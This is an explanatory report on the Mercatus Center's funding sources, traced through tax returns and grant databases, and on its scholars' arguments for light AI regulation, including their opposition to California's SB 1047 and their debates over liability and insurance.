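# The Mercatus Center's work on AI policy and its funding

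## What the Mercatus Center is and who pays for it

The Mercatus Center at George Mason University is a free-market research centre in Arlington, Virginia. Its scholars write policy briefs, comments to government agencies and commentary on subjects from monetary policy to housing. In recent years they have also written on artificial intelligence (AI), where they mostly oppose rules that would make developers seek official approval before building or releasing a model. The industrialist Charles Koch and foundations that he or his family founded or control have supported the centre since the 1980s. Critics ask whether the centre's views on regulation follow its donors' interests, which is a separate question from whether its arguments are sound. Answering it requires knowing who the donors are, and public records only partly show who they are.

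The economist Richard Fink founded the centre around 1980 at Rutgers University in New Jersey, as the Center for the Study of Market Processes. It moved to George Mason, a public university in Virginia, later in the 1980s and took its present name in 1999. *Mercatus Center, George Mason University*, a profile by DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate-change denial, dates the first money from Koch Industries to the move to George Mason. Fink later became an executive vice president of Koch Industries and a member of its board.

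Mercatus is a separate corporation from George Mason University. It is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the American legal form for charities, so donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It takes no money from the university or from any government, and it employs its own staff, although several of its senior figures also teach economics at George Mason.

Benjamin Klutsey directs the centre and Tyler Cowen, a George Mason economist, chairs the board. Charles Koch is now an emeritus board member. ProPublica's *Mercatus Center Inc*, a page in a database of charity tax returns, lists him as a director up to the year ending August 2019 but not afterwards. Fink and Brian Hooks, who have also worked for Koch organisations, were still on the board in the year to August 2024. Hooks was Mercatus's chief operating officer until June 2014 and president of the Charles Koch Foundation by 2015.

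### Income, spending and staff

Tax-exempt organisations in the United States file a yearly public return, Form 990, that lists their income, spending and grants. The Mercatus Center's *Form 990* (2025) covers September 2023 to August 2024. The centre took in $39.3 million that year, 95 percent of it from gifts, and spent $44.8 million. It had 233 employees, but this counts everyone on its payroll forms for a calendar year, so the full-time staff is probably smaller. For 2025, income was $48.3 million and spending was $40.9 million.

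ProPublica puts Mercatus's income at $11.7 million in the year to August 2011 and $30.8 million in the year to August 2019. Income rose to $71.9 million the next year and was near $50 million in each of the two years after that.

### How a gift reaches Mercatus

The simplest way to fund the Mercatus Center is a direct gift. When a foundation gives, its own tax return lists the recipient, the amount and usually a few words on the purpose. There is no such list for gifts from people or companies. Mercatus must report its largest contributors to the tax authorities, but the public copy of its return omits their names. For the year to August 2024, it disclosed four contributions from unnamed contributors, of $16.4 million, $6.3 million, $6.0 million and $1.2 million. These total $29.8 million, or 80 percent of that year's gifts.

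A donor can also fund Mercatus through the George Mason University Foundation, a charity that collects private gifts for the university and its affiliates. The donor's return shows a grant to the university foundation, and the university foundation's return shows a payment to Mercatus, but nothing in either return connects the two sums. They may not be the same money, because the university foundation serves the whole university. Its income was $123.2 million in the year to June 2023, according to Cause IQ, a charity database. Virginia law requires the university to report on its foundations every year, but George Mason's report gives their total spending and the shares that go to purposes such as scholarships and faculty pay, without naming donors.

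Sometimes a published contract provides the missing information. The Charles Koch Foundation's *2018 George Mason University Economics Agreement* (2021) required the university foundation to hold the Koch gift in a "segregated and restricted fund" called the Economics - CKF Fund. The money was for three new faculty posts in the economics department, and the university proposed that the new professors be affiliated with Mercatus. (Older agreements, which became public in 2018, had set off a dispute about donors' role in hiring.) A gift like this benefits Mercatus by giving it affiliated scholars, but the money may never enter Mercatus's accounts.

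The remaining route is a donor-advised fund, a charitable account at a sponsoring organisation. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends grants, which the sponsor pays and records under its own name. Vanguard Charitable runs such accounts for the general public, while DonorsTrust and its affiliate Donors Capital Fund run them for conservative and libertarian donors. The DonorsTrust grant list that Siviq reproduces has columns for recipient, location, legal category, purpose and amount, but not for the account holder, so readers can't tell from it whose money funded a grant.

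Money can also pass through more than one conduit. Vanguard Charitable gave the university foundation $215,562 in 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *George Mason University Foundation Inc*, a page compiled from tax returns. Anyone looking for the original source of that money would have to trace it through both organisations.

### The visible Koch share from 1985 to 2015

DeSmog published a table of grants to Mercatus over three decades, using data from a project called Conservative Transparency. The recorded total is $92.2 million.

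| Recorded source | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Koch-linked foundations, under their own names | $9.3 million | 10% |
| George Mason University Foundation | $51.1 million | 55% |
| DonorsTrust and Donors Capital Fund | $16.6 million | 18% |
| All other recorded donors | $15.2 million | 17% |

The first row covers only the funding with a Koch name attached, which is 10 percent of the recorded total. Another 73 percent came from conduits, and the table doesn't show who gave to them. The Koch share of the recorded total could therefore be anywhere from 10 percent, if none of the conduit money was Koch money, to 83 percent, if all of it was. Both extremes are implausible, but the table alone is not enough to narrow the range.

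The yearly figures show grants from Koch-linked foundations of $3.9 million in 2006, $2.7 million in 2007 and $1.1 million in 2008. The only later entry is $11,000 in 2012. Charles Koch remained on the board throughout this period, and Mercatus's income kept growing. His foundations may have nearly stopped supporting a centre he helped to govern, or their support may have taken another route. The large sums that the Charles Koch Foundation has more recently paid to the university foundation make the second explanation more likely, though they do not prove it.

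The total may also count some money twice. DeSmog notes that the table includes both grants made directly to Mercatus and grants earmarked for Mercatus but paid through the university or its foundation. If a Koch foundation gave the university foundation $1 million for Mercatus, and the university foundation passed it on, the table could list the money in both foundations' rows, so that Mercatus seems to have received $2 million. How often this happened is unknown, and DeSmog cautions that it has not verified all the data.

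A second and probably larger error runs in the opposite direction, because the table must be missing a good deal of money. ProPublica's figures for contributions to Mercatus in the five years to August 2015 add up to $85.7 million, nearly as much as the table shows for thirty-one years. The missing money presumably includes gifts from individuals, who file no public list of their donations. The percentages above are therefore shares of the traced grants, not of the centre's income.

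### Donors since 2021

Mercatus received $182.0 million in contributions from all sources in the four years to August 2024, according to ProPublica. Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc* lists $210.9 million from the George Mason University Foundation alone between 2021 and 2024, which cannot be right because it exceeds that total.

The likely cause is that Grantable counted grants twice. It lists eight grants from the university foundation in four years, and the two for 2024 are both exactly $24,613,914. Grantable's *George Mason University Foundation Inc*, which covers the foundation's giving, lists that payment once. If grants were counted twice in every year, the true total is about $105 million, or 58 percent of contributions. Only the university foundation's own returns could confirm this estimate.

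The corrected figure of $24.6 million may not belong to Mercatus's year to August 2024, when the largest single contribution it reported was $16.4 million. The George Mason University Foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 covers July 2022 to June 2023, so a "2024" payment probably falls between July 2024 and June 2025 and would mostly belong to Mercatus's following year. Kindora's *George Mason University Foundation Inc* supports this reading, since it gives 2025 as the date of another payment that Grantable puts in 2024.

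Vanguard Charitable comes next, with $34.5 million in four yearly grants, about 19 percent of contributions. If the estimate for the university foundation is right, the foundation and Vanguard together passed on roughly three-quarters of the gifts to Mercatus in these years. That is close to the 73 percent in DeSmog's table, which has DonorsTrust in place of Vanguard. DonorsTrust is not on Grantable's list of the 25 largest funders.

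No Koch-linked foundation is on that list either. But the Charles Koch Foundation gave the university foundation $23,675,637 in 2024, according to Zeffy's *Charles Koch Foundation*. The Koch foundation's next largest grant that year, $6.1 million, went to the Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian organisation with close ties to Mercatus. The Koch foundation also gave the university foundation $17.4 million, probably in 2023. Grantable labels this money 2024 but places it in a year with 141 grants, which is 2023 on Grantable's *Charles Koch Foundation*.

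Some of the $23.7 million that went into the university foundation may be part of the $24.6 million that came out for Mercatus, but Koch grants to George Mason have often gone elsewhere. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported on an earlier filing in which George Mason received $8.2 million from the Koch foundation. Of this, $5.9 million was for the Institute for Humane Studies, and the rest went to the law school, the economics department and another research centre. InfluenceWatch's *Charles G Koch Charitable Foundation* lists Mercatus among the groups that regularly receive the foundation's grants. The foundation therefore almost certainly supports Mercatus, but the amount is uncertain.

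A second Koch-linked grant-maker, Stand Together Trust, has the same Arlington address and phone number as the Charles Koch Foundation. Stand Together Trust's *2024 Form 990 Public Disclosure Copy* (2025) reports $132.5 million in grants that year. The trust is not on Grantable's list of the 25 largest funders of Mercatus, the smallest of which gave $115,000. It could still have given Mercatus a smaller grant directly, or money through an intermediary.

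The named donors gave far less. The John Templeton Foundation, which supports research on religion, science and freedom, gave $3.1 million over the four years. Three conservative foundations, the Sarah Scaife Foundation, the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, and the Searle Freedom Trust, gave between $1.2 million and $1.5 million each. Together, the four gave about 4 percent of contributions.

There is also evidence of very large private donors whom these lists miss. To show that it qualifies as a publicly supported charity, the Mercatus Center had to calculate how much it received from large donors over the five years to August 2024. The calculation excludes governments and publicly supported charities, and counts only what each remaining donor gave above a threshold of 2 percent of total support, about $5.2 million. The excess was $61.8 million, so one or more private donors must have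 given at least $67 million in total, about a quarter of all contributions. They may have given directly or through an intermediary, since federal tax rules attribute a gift earmarked for a particular charity to the original donor. Much of the money may be several years old, because the period includes the exceptional year to August 2020.

### Technology companies and gifts for AI

None of the 25 largest funders on Grantable's list is a technology company, but two are foundations built on technology fortunes. A fund of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, gave $500,000 in 2023 and 2024. Investor Peter Thiel's Thiel Foundation gave $250,000 in 2021. The DeFi Education Fund, which advocates for a branch of the cryptocurrency industry, gave $125,000.

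However, the absence of companies from Grantable's data is weak evidence that none fund Mercatus. Grantable draws on the returns of tax-exempt organisations, and an ordinary company that gives to Mercatus files no such return. The drug industry's trade association appears, with $25,000 in 2024, because it is tax-exempt. Mercatus has taken corporate money in the past, including $415,000 from ExxonMobil listed in DeSmog's table. A similar gift from an AI developer could go unnoticed unless the company or Mercatus announced it.

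These records contain no gift earmarked for AI, though some of the 30 most recent grants that Grantable itemises, all from 2024, have specific purposes, such as research on housing and land use or a conference on free enterprise. Mercatus has no public AI budget and divides its programme spending into broad categories, the largest being university research and teaching ($17.2 million in the year to August 2024), applied policy research ($10.2 million) and student programmes ($7.1 million). Work on AI regulation presumably falls mainly under applied research, which also covers the centre's other policy subjects. General support and conduit money can pay for any of this work, so a donor interested in AI policy could support it without earmarking a gift.

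Mercatus also makes grants, some of them through Emergent Ventures, Cowen's programme for people and projects he considers promising. The Schmidts' 2024 gift of $250,000 was for the programme's work in Africa and the Caribbean. In the year to August 2024 Mercatus paid out $9.9 million in grants of all kinds. The largest, $1.1 million, went to the Kyiv School of Economics. One recipient with AI in its name, Airstrip AI, a company with a Delaware address, received $25,000. The tax return gives the purpose of that grant, like those to all the other American organisations listed, as research and education. It does not mark which grants belong to Emergent Ventures, and it reports grants to individuals only as totals by type, without names, so it cannot show how much the programme spends on AI. Nor do these grants show who pays for the work of Mercatus's own scholars on AI policy, since they are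 payments out of Mercatus.

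## The case Mercatus scholars make for light regulation of AI

In the AI debate, prior restraint means requiring approval, a licence or certification in advance. Most Mercatus scholars who write on AI prefer after-the-fact accountability, which relies on courts and existing law once harm has occurred. Ben Brophy, a Mercatus vice president, described the centre's AI work in those terms in a January 2026 newsletter, *What's Next for Mercatus in 2026*. The only scholar he named as a basis for that work was Ryan Hauser, a research fellow. The main ideas come from earlier Mercatus scholars, who disagreed about how far to trust courts and when regulation is acceptable.

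### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer spent twelve years at Mercatus before moving to the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. He is the best-known advocate of permissionless innovation, the principle that the law should allow new technologies by default and restrict them only when someone shows serious harm. Its main effect is to move the burden of proof from the developer, who under a precautionary rule must show that a product is safe, to the government, which must show that it is dangerous. There is often too little evidence about a new technology to show either, so the default decides many cases.

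Thierer thinks the American "try-first" approach has served the country well. In testimony to Congress, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, he contrasted it with Europe's "regulate-first" model, which he warned state governments were importing. He opposes licensing but not all regulation. In a December 2023 post on Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog to which he has long contributed, he preferred sectoral regulation to general-purpose licensing. A medical regulator would deal with AI in medicine and a transport regulator with AI in cars, but no agency would license AI as such.

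Mercatus still holds to the principle, advocating on its *Technology and Innovation* research page that experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default". The word "generally" is important because allowing experiments by default is a good policy only if the first mistakes are small enough to recover from.

### Rules for conduct or rules for models

Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technologist who was then a research fellow at Mercatus, made a more practical version of the argument. His AI Policy Guide is an online primer for policymakers, with chapters on data, algorithms and microchips. In October 2024 he followed it with *Shaping the AI Revolution*, a brief for federal leaders written with his colleague Dean Ball. In it, Mittelsteadt (2024) compared AI to electric light in 1879, when nobody had yet discovered the electron. He expected the main future worries to differ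 from those legislators were trying to predict.

He concluded from this that people learn a technology's dangers mostly by using it widely, so a rule that restricts use also limits knowledge of the risks. He also concluded that it is impossible to certify a model as free of risk before release, since laboratory tests can't reproduce everything that users will do. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which also favours light regulation, made a similar point in an article on the website of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules. He said that government approval would create "a false sense of security".

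This is a good argument against demanding proof of zero risk, but few licensing systems demand that. Drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects, after trials that miss some rare ones. A licence for AI models could likewise require a developer to test for a few specific dangers without certifying the model as safe in every use.

Mittelsteadt also concludes that laws should target what people do rather than the models they use. Fraud and theft have been crimes for centuries, while a rule written around today's models may soon be obsolete. His example is the Federal Communications Commission, which confirmed that an existing law on automated telephone calls also covers AI-generated voices, so no new statute was needed. The approach works less well when nobody has done anything plainly illegal, as when a model causes an accident that neither its developer nor its user intended.

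Mittelsteadt supported some government action. He wanted agencies to have more staff and better technical tools, and he asked Congress to fund the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws that had a growing backlog. He also accepted prior approval in one field, medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve these devices before sale, and by autumn 2024 it had approved more than 900 that contain AI. Mittelsteadt did not propose ending this requirement, and he favorably cited an FDA plan for a more flexible process that would let manufacturers keep updating approved devices.

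### Compute thresholds and the cost of licences

Some AI laws and bills use a compute threshold, applying only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. This approach has the advantages that developers know before training whether the law will apply, and that small firms usually fall below the threshold. Ball, who worked in Mercatus's Artificial Intelligence & Progress Project, opposed such rules in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The Mercatus Center lists two of his posts on the subject, *Compute Thresholds Are Ineffective* and *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*.

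The basic problem is that computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and better methods each year halve the computation needed for a given level of ability. In two years, a developer could match a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today using only 10²⁶, which the law would not cover. Decentralised training would also make the law harder to enforce, because it spreads one training run over many sites, where a regulator would find it harder to observe the total computation.

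A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date, though it may still be useful for a time. If the largest training runs produce the most capable new models, the threshold will cover those models when they first appear, even if it later misses cheaper ones with the same abilities. A legislature could also lower the threshold every few years, but it would then cover more firms, including smaller ones.

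Mercatus scholars think that regulation protects large companies from smaller competitors. Complying with a rule costs roughly the same whatever a firm's size. A $10 million licence would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.1 percent of that revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $50 million in revenue 20 percent. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), Satya Marar, a Mercatus scholar who writes on competition, cites a study that found 33 percent fewer new apps than expected in the European market after the European Union adopted its data protection law.

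That law applied to firms of every size, so it is only loosely comparable to a licence for the most advanced models. Only a few companies can afford to train such models, and a compute threshold is one way to exempt the others. The two criticisms therefore conflict, because without a threshold or some other test of size, a licensing rule would fall on the small firms that Marar wants to protect.

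### Courts, contracts and transparency

If government doesn't approve models in advance, courts will have to do most of the regulating. Marar thinks they are well suited to it. He argues that judges have often applied general principles sensibly to new technologies, and that they are less prone than agencies or legislatures to political bias or capture by industry.

Ball trusts courts much less. In February 2025, while still at Mercatus, he published a two-part essay on Hyperdimensional, *How Should AI Liability Work?*, about tort, the law under which people sue for wrongful injury. In Part I, he argued that AI was not exempt from such suits. In Part II, he warned that they could halt the software industry's growth. Judges had created much of American product liability without a vote in any legislature, and he feared that they would extend it to AI. Replying to readers on Hyperdimensional,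 he objected to leaving highly technical decisions to "random judges and juries" and proposed limiting or ending most tort liability for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on.

This disagreement is central to the Mercatus position because holding developers accountable after harm has occurred normally means taking them to court. Someone who accepts both Mercatus's opposition to licensing and Ball's doubts about tort liability needs another way to make developers careful.

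Ball preferred that a business using an AI system agree by contract with the developer on who pays if something goes wrong. AI systems could negotiate the terms quickly. The developer might cover more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. Private bodies could settle disputes. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance contracts, and developers who took part would gain protection from tort suits.

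Customers can't judge such a contract unless they know something about the model, so Ball would require developers to publish basic information on its training, reliability, security and test results. He also supported transparency requirements and whistleblower protections for the leading AI laboratories. His Mercatus staff page lists a podcast appearance on the subject. Rules like these apply before any harm has occurred, but developers can follow them without asking permission, so the rules are consistent with opposition to prior restraint.

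He also described two compromises that he considered plausible. In one, developers would accept a central regulator in return for immunity from lawsuits or firm limits on them. The regulator might resemble the FDA, or it might be a private body like the one that oversees American securities brokers. In the other, industry or a standards body would write down best practices, and firms that followed them would be largely safe from liability. Firms could choose not to follow them and risk being found liable in court. Ball worried that political pressures would distort a central regulator, but the first compromise still comes close to the licensing that Mercatus opposes.

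Several readers objected that a bystander has no contract with the developer. One added that courts already treat compliance with industry standards as evidence of care, though a jury may disagree, whereas Ball's second compromise would let companies set their own standard. Ball replied that contracts can provide for some injuries to outsiders, that injuries to wholly uninvolved people are probably rare, and that contract and tort can coexist. His reply is reasonable for everyday business losses but weakest for large accidents, in which most victims would not be parties to the contract.

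### Hauser, Cowen and the labour economists

Hauser takes a more philosophical approach. In the founding essay of his newsletter, Machine Culture, he argued that talk of apocalypse and paradise makes for bad policy. If an outcome has infinite value, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite loss, and policies can't be compared. He favours local, decentralised governance that changes as people learn to live with AI. He also adopts the view of Mittelsteadt and Brent Skorup, another former Mercatus scholar, that AI is many technologies with different uses. But he expects AI to create "fat-tail threats", extreme events that are more likely than ordinary experience suggests, and he warns that ignoring them is dangerous.

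Tyler Cowen, who chairs the Mercatus board, has been calmer about the pace of change. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that neither financial markets nor growth experts were then predicting very rapid growth from AI, and that he saw no reason to disagree. The Hoover Institution (2026), introducing an interview with him in February, described him as unworried about AI's effects on the workplace. Neither remark deals with catastrophe, and a technology could help someone build a weapon even if it added little to growth for years.

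Much of the centre's current AI research concerns jobs. In *AI and the American Workforce* (2026), Liya Palagashvili, who directs labour policy at Mercatus, told a Senate subcommittee in July that the evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI. Her research suggests that some work is moving out of companies and into self-employment. Between early 2024 and early 2026, applications to start businesses that seemed unlikely to hire anyone rose 26.8 percent in sectors with high exposure to AI and fell 0.4 percent in construction and wholesale trade. She cautions that these figures don't show that AI was the cause. She asked Congress for better statistics, benefits that workers can take from job to job, and tax rules that treat spending on training more like spending on machines.

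Her colleague Revana Sharfuddin argued in *AI's Potential for the Future of Work* (2025) that AI's effect on workers depends on how employers use it, and that it could revive middle-skill jobs. Both economists take the same approach as the centre's work on safety, which is to measure what happens and help people adapt before restricting the technology. This approach suits labour markets fairly well, since a government that reacts late to job losses can still help the people who lost their jobs.

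### A harm larger than the developer

Liability is supposed to make companies careful as well as to compensate victims. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours holding AI developers liable, used car accidents to explain the logic in the AXRP episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Drivers who must pay for the injuries they cause have a reason to slow down and stay off their phones. This assumes that the person responsible can pay.

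Suppose a developer has $10 billion and is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. A safety measure that costs $100 million would remove the danger, so its benefit to society far exceeds its cost. But the developer can't lose more than it has. Its expected loss from lawsuits is one-thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million, and the measure costs ten times that. A developer that looks only at its own finances will release the model without it. If the disaster happens, the victims recover one cent for each dollar they lost.

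A developer with assets *A* that faces a probability *p* of causing a larger harm *H* has reason to spend at most *pA* on prevention, although spending up to *pH* would be worthwhile. A company with a high stock-market value has more reason to be careful because it has more to lose, but much of that value would vanish in the disaster before victims could claim it. If the harm is irreversible, as with mass deaths, money can't undo it even when the company can pay.

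Ball conceded much of this. He wrote that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. He suggested collective insurance, like the federally supported scheme for nuclear power, or technical standards aimed narrowly at catastrophic risk. In the example, if the law required $200 billion of cover and the insurer priced it accurately, the premium would be about $200 million without the safety measure and almost nothing with it, so the developer would buy the measure. Victims would still recover only about a fifth of their losses. The insurer would also have to know the odds, and Ball said that good quantitative models of these risks hardly exist. A duty to insure would itself be a condition that developers must meet before release.

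Another proposal, from a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, is for courts to award larger punitive damages. A developer whose system caused a small accident would also pay for the uninsurable catastrophe it had risked but not caused, while it still had money. Courts would have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, which the commentary calls a formidable challenge, though one that regulators face too. Contributors to Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, considered tort law useful but secondary in controlling the most advanced AI, and said they would probably prefer administrative regulation if forced to choose.

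The best reply open to Mercatus scholars is that a regulator who approves models in advance can't tell which ones are dangerous either. It will block some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones, and the public will lose the medicines and other benefits that the blocked models would have brought. Mittelsteadt proposes instead making society less vulnerable, for example by fixing software flaws and deciding in advance which infrastructure to protect first. These measures would help no matter who caused the harm, even if it were a foreign developer that American licensing couldn't reach.

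This reply has force, but it doesn't require a regulator to do nothing. In the example, the safety measure is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 10,000, so a regulator could overestimate the danger almost tenfold and still be right to require it. The regulator does need to know that the measure works, which is uncertain for many AI risks. Hauser's warning about infinite stakes doesn't apply, because every number in the example is finite. After-the-fact accountability remains a reasonable answer to common harms that developers can afford to pay for. For rare and enormous harms, Ball's own conclusion that accountability needs help from insurance or standards seems right.

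### Changes of position in 2025 and 2026

The centre's general position stayed the same as models advanced. Brophy's newsletter restated it in January 2026, and two months later Marar praised a federal plan for AI legislation because it largely followed permissionless innovation. Thierer has not softened his opposition to prior control either. In September 2026 the R Street Institute published *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*, in which he and Nicholas Thielman condemned the bill. A 2025 R Street article was more open to other kinds of rules. It suggested that Congress could consider model safety and transparency when it overrode state laws.

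Ball's views changed the most. In February 2024 he attacked SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in a post titled "California's Effort to Strangle AI". A year later he wrote that one of his own proposals was "not that different" from it. He still disliked tort law, but he expected judges to extend it to AI whatever legislators did. He also thought it plausible that modern AI was more dangerous than ordinary software. He wanted to preserve the practical protection from lawsuits that traditional software companies have enjoyed, but was no longer sure how long AI developers should keep it.

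## How Mercatus has tried to influence AI bills and agencies

Mercatus takes no institutional position on AI bills or other public policy, and its scholars write under their own names. As a charity, it may do only limited lobbying, but it can publish analysis and respond when agencies ask for public comments. Its scholars have tried to influence AI policy mainly through commentary and short briefs. Dean Ball was the most active of them in 2024 and early 2025, and he devoted much of his effort to opposing California's SB 1047.

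### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, which it identified by training cost and amount of computation. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to carry out "a full shutdown", according to bill text that Digital Trends quoted. Companies that supplied the computing power would also have had duties, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen developers.

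Ball explained his main objections in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog that Tyler Cowen co-writes. The bill then required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no "hazardous capability", whether it acted alone or at someone's direction. Ball thought this very hard to guarantee for a general-purpose tool. He wrote that if a user asked GPT-4 for a phishing email aimed at a water treatment plant, the bill might well count that as a hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if the law had made them promise, at the risk of prison, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

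He also worried about open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to download. A developer can't monitor or cut off someone who runs a copy on their own machine, so he expected the bill to make it nearly impossible to release the most advanced models this way. While the bill was before the State Assembly, he said on a Lawfare podcast that California was in effect legislating for all Americans.

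Ball overstated the threat of prison, since perjury means knowingly making a false statement, not making an honest mistake. The difficulty of the guarantee was a more serious problem. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, made the same complaint, objecting that developers would have to certify a model's safety before they began testing it. The group cited an article Ball had written for the Orange County Register, so his work did reach the campaign against the bill.

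In August the legislature amended the bill, replacing the criminal penalty for perjury with civil penalties and requiring developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" of safety. From the New World, a newsletter opposed to SB 1047, recommended an article by Ball that listed changes to the bill. The shutdown requirement covered models that a company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This addressed part of the open-source objection, because a developer does not control the copies that other people have downloaded.

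The Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action sponsored SB 1047. After the fight over the bill ended, anonymous supporters told Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers AI risk, that the bill was light-touch and that they had gladly guaranteed it would apply only to companies able to pay the costs. They also disputed the view, common at Mercatus, that the law should govern conduct and leave models alone. They argued that a rule about conduct would not stop a terrorist group from adapting a freely available model to make a biological weapon, and that the developer was the only party likely to obey a California law.

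Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public false confidence. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI was developing.

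Some of this resembles what Ball had written about compute thresholds and general-purpose tools, but Newsom disagreed with him on other points. Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be justified.

There is no evidence that Mercatus caused the veto. Newsom's message mentions neither Ball nor the centre. The bill's supporters who spoke to Astral Codex Ten were partly guessing, but they suspected Silicon Valley investors rather than Mercatus. Their first suspect was Ron Conway, a billionaire who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021.

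After the veto, Wiener said that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, Legal Dive reported. Ball was more conciliatory than in his earlier attacks. In an essay, "What Comes After SB 1047?", which the Alexander Hamilton Institute summarised, he said the bill was "biting off more than it could chew". He suggested splitting it into smaller questions, such as whether to require audits of the most advanced models, protect whistleblowers at AI companies, or make those companies disclose more.

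### The comment on draft guideline AI 800-1

Ball's Mercatus page lists many newsletter posts and media appearances but only one public interest comment, which he sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that then housed the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). In July 2024, AISI had published a draft guideline, AI 800-1, on how developers could keep people from misusing powerful models. In *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, submitted on the last day of the comment period, Ball (2024) complained that the draft treated open-source AI as "an inconvenient afterthought".

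One of the draft's objectives was to manage the risk of model theft, which makes little sense for a developer who releases the model openly. Of the draft's 14 example safeguards, Ball counted nine that were incompatible with open release and a tenth that seemed to discourage it. The other four applied only to steps taken before release, so any developer could follow them.

He asked the institute to add guidelines for open-source developers, for instance on new methods that make it harder for users to remove a model's safeguards by training it further. The request was modest, since the guidelines were voluntary and he did not ask the institute to withdraw them. He argued that any major security incident since the institute's founding could have happened without open-source AI. The institute was less than a year old, so this was a short record for judging more capable models.

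### Briefs for federal and state leaders

Mittelsteadt wrote the October 2024 brief *Shaping the AI Revolution* for federal leaders, and Ball wrote a brief of the same name for states and cities. The briefs share four principles: make government more agile, look for engineering solutions first, encourage wide use of AI, and regulate conduct before models.

Mittelsteadt wanted federal agencies to work out which of their existing powers applied to AI and to publish the answers. An executive order had called for something similar in 2020, but only 12 percent of agencies complied. He therefore proposed that the Office of Management and Budget or another agency coordinate the work, and that Congress legislate if nothing happened. The answers would go into a "regulatory map" showing which agency was responsible for which use of AI.

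He also proposed:

- reports on each agency's technical staff and equipment
- scholarships for AI students who agree to work for the government
- research money and prizes for tools that detect AI-generated evidence
- regular surveys of how widely businesses use AI
- studies by the AI Safety Institute of particular problems, such as AI-related cyberattacks
- a narrower definition of critical infrastructure, which at the time included even casinos and zoos.

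Most of these measures would cost public money, but none would restrict what a developer could build.

Ball recommended that state attorneys general or other officials review state law for gaps that leave harmful uses of AI unpunished and for needless barriers to useful ones. He supported laws that require AI systems to identify themselves as AI. He opposed requiring people to disclose their use of AI in their own writing or images, and pointed out that nobody has to disclose the use of Photoshop.

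Most of his twelve options were about how government itself should use AI. Each agency would appoint a chief AI officer to promote the technology without becoming an internal regulator, and a board chaired by the governor would share what agencies learned. Agencies would start by using AI for internal, low-risk tasks, avoid depending on one supplier, and be free to experiment without lengthy impact assessments. He suggested, for example, using AI to maintain or convert old benefits software written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that few programmers still know.

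Six months later, *State AI Policy Principles* (Ball 2025) condensed the state brief to one page. It repeats the four principles and recommends that states update and harmonise existing law, set standards for government use of AI, and lead by using AI themselves. It does not endorse or oppose any particular bill.

### The deepfake study

State legislators introduced more than 300 bills on deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of people, in their 2024 sessions. That October, *The Deepfake Challenge* (Ball 2024) examined whether existing law already covered the harm. Ball found that it often did, but with many gaps. Some states protected only public figures, some did not protect a person's voice, and many allowed lawsuits only when the misuse was commercial. He concluded that many states needed a new law, although Mercatus usually prefers to rely on existing laws.

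Ball recommended punishing people who distribute a deepfake with provable malicious or deceptive intent, but not those who merely make one. The law would exempt satire, news and political speech, and would protect a person's likeness for at most five years after death. Social media platforms would have a fixed time, perhaps ten business days, to take down malicious content when a victim asked, and those that complied would be protected from legal liability. Ball also advised states not to impose liability on platforms at all. The two recommendations are hard to reconcile, because protection from liability gives a platform a reason to comply only if it could otherwise be liable.

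Ball thought it was too early to require watermarks on all AI-generated content. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a watermark biases those choices in a pattern that software can detect. Short texts contain too few words to show the pattern reliably, and editing can destroy it. Another method attaches a record of origin to an image or video file, but a screenshot won't include the record.

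Ball's main example of a bill that went too far was AB 3211, which the California Assembly passed unanimously and OpenAI supported. It would have required watermarks that were "difficult to remove", without defining that phrase, and required large websites to label content as synthetic or not. The bill had already failed when the study came out, but Ball had criticised it in his newsletter in July.

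He did want states to use detection tools on one kind of document, those that people submit to courts and agencies under penalty of perjury. The requirement would begin in 2026 or 2027, to leave time for better tools, and officials would treat a positive result as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

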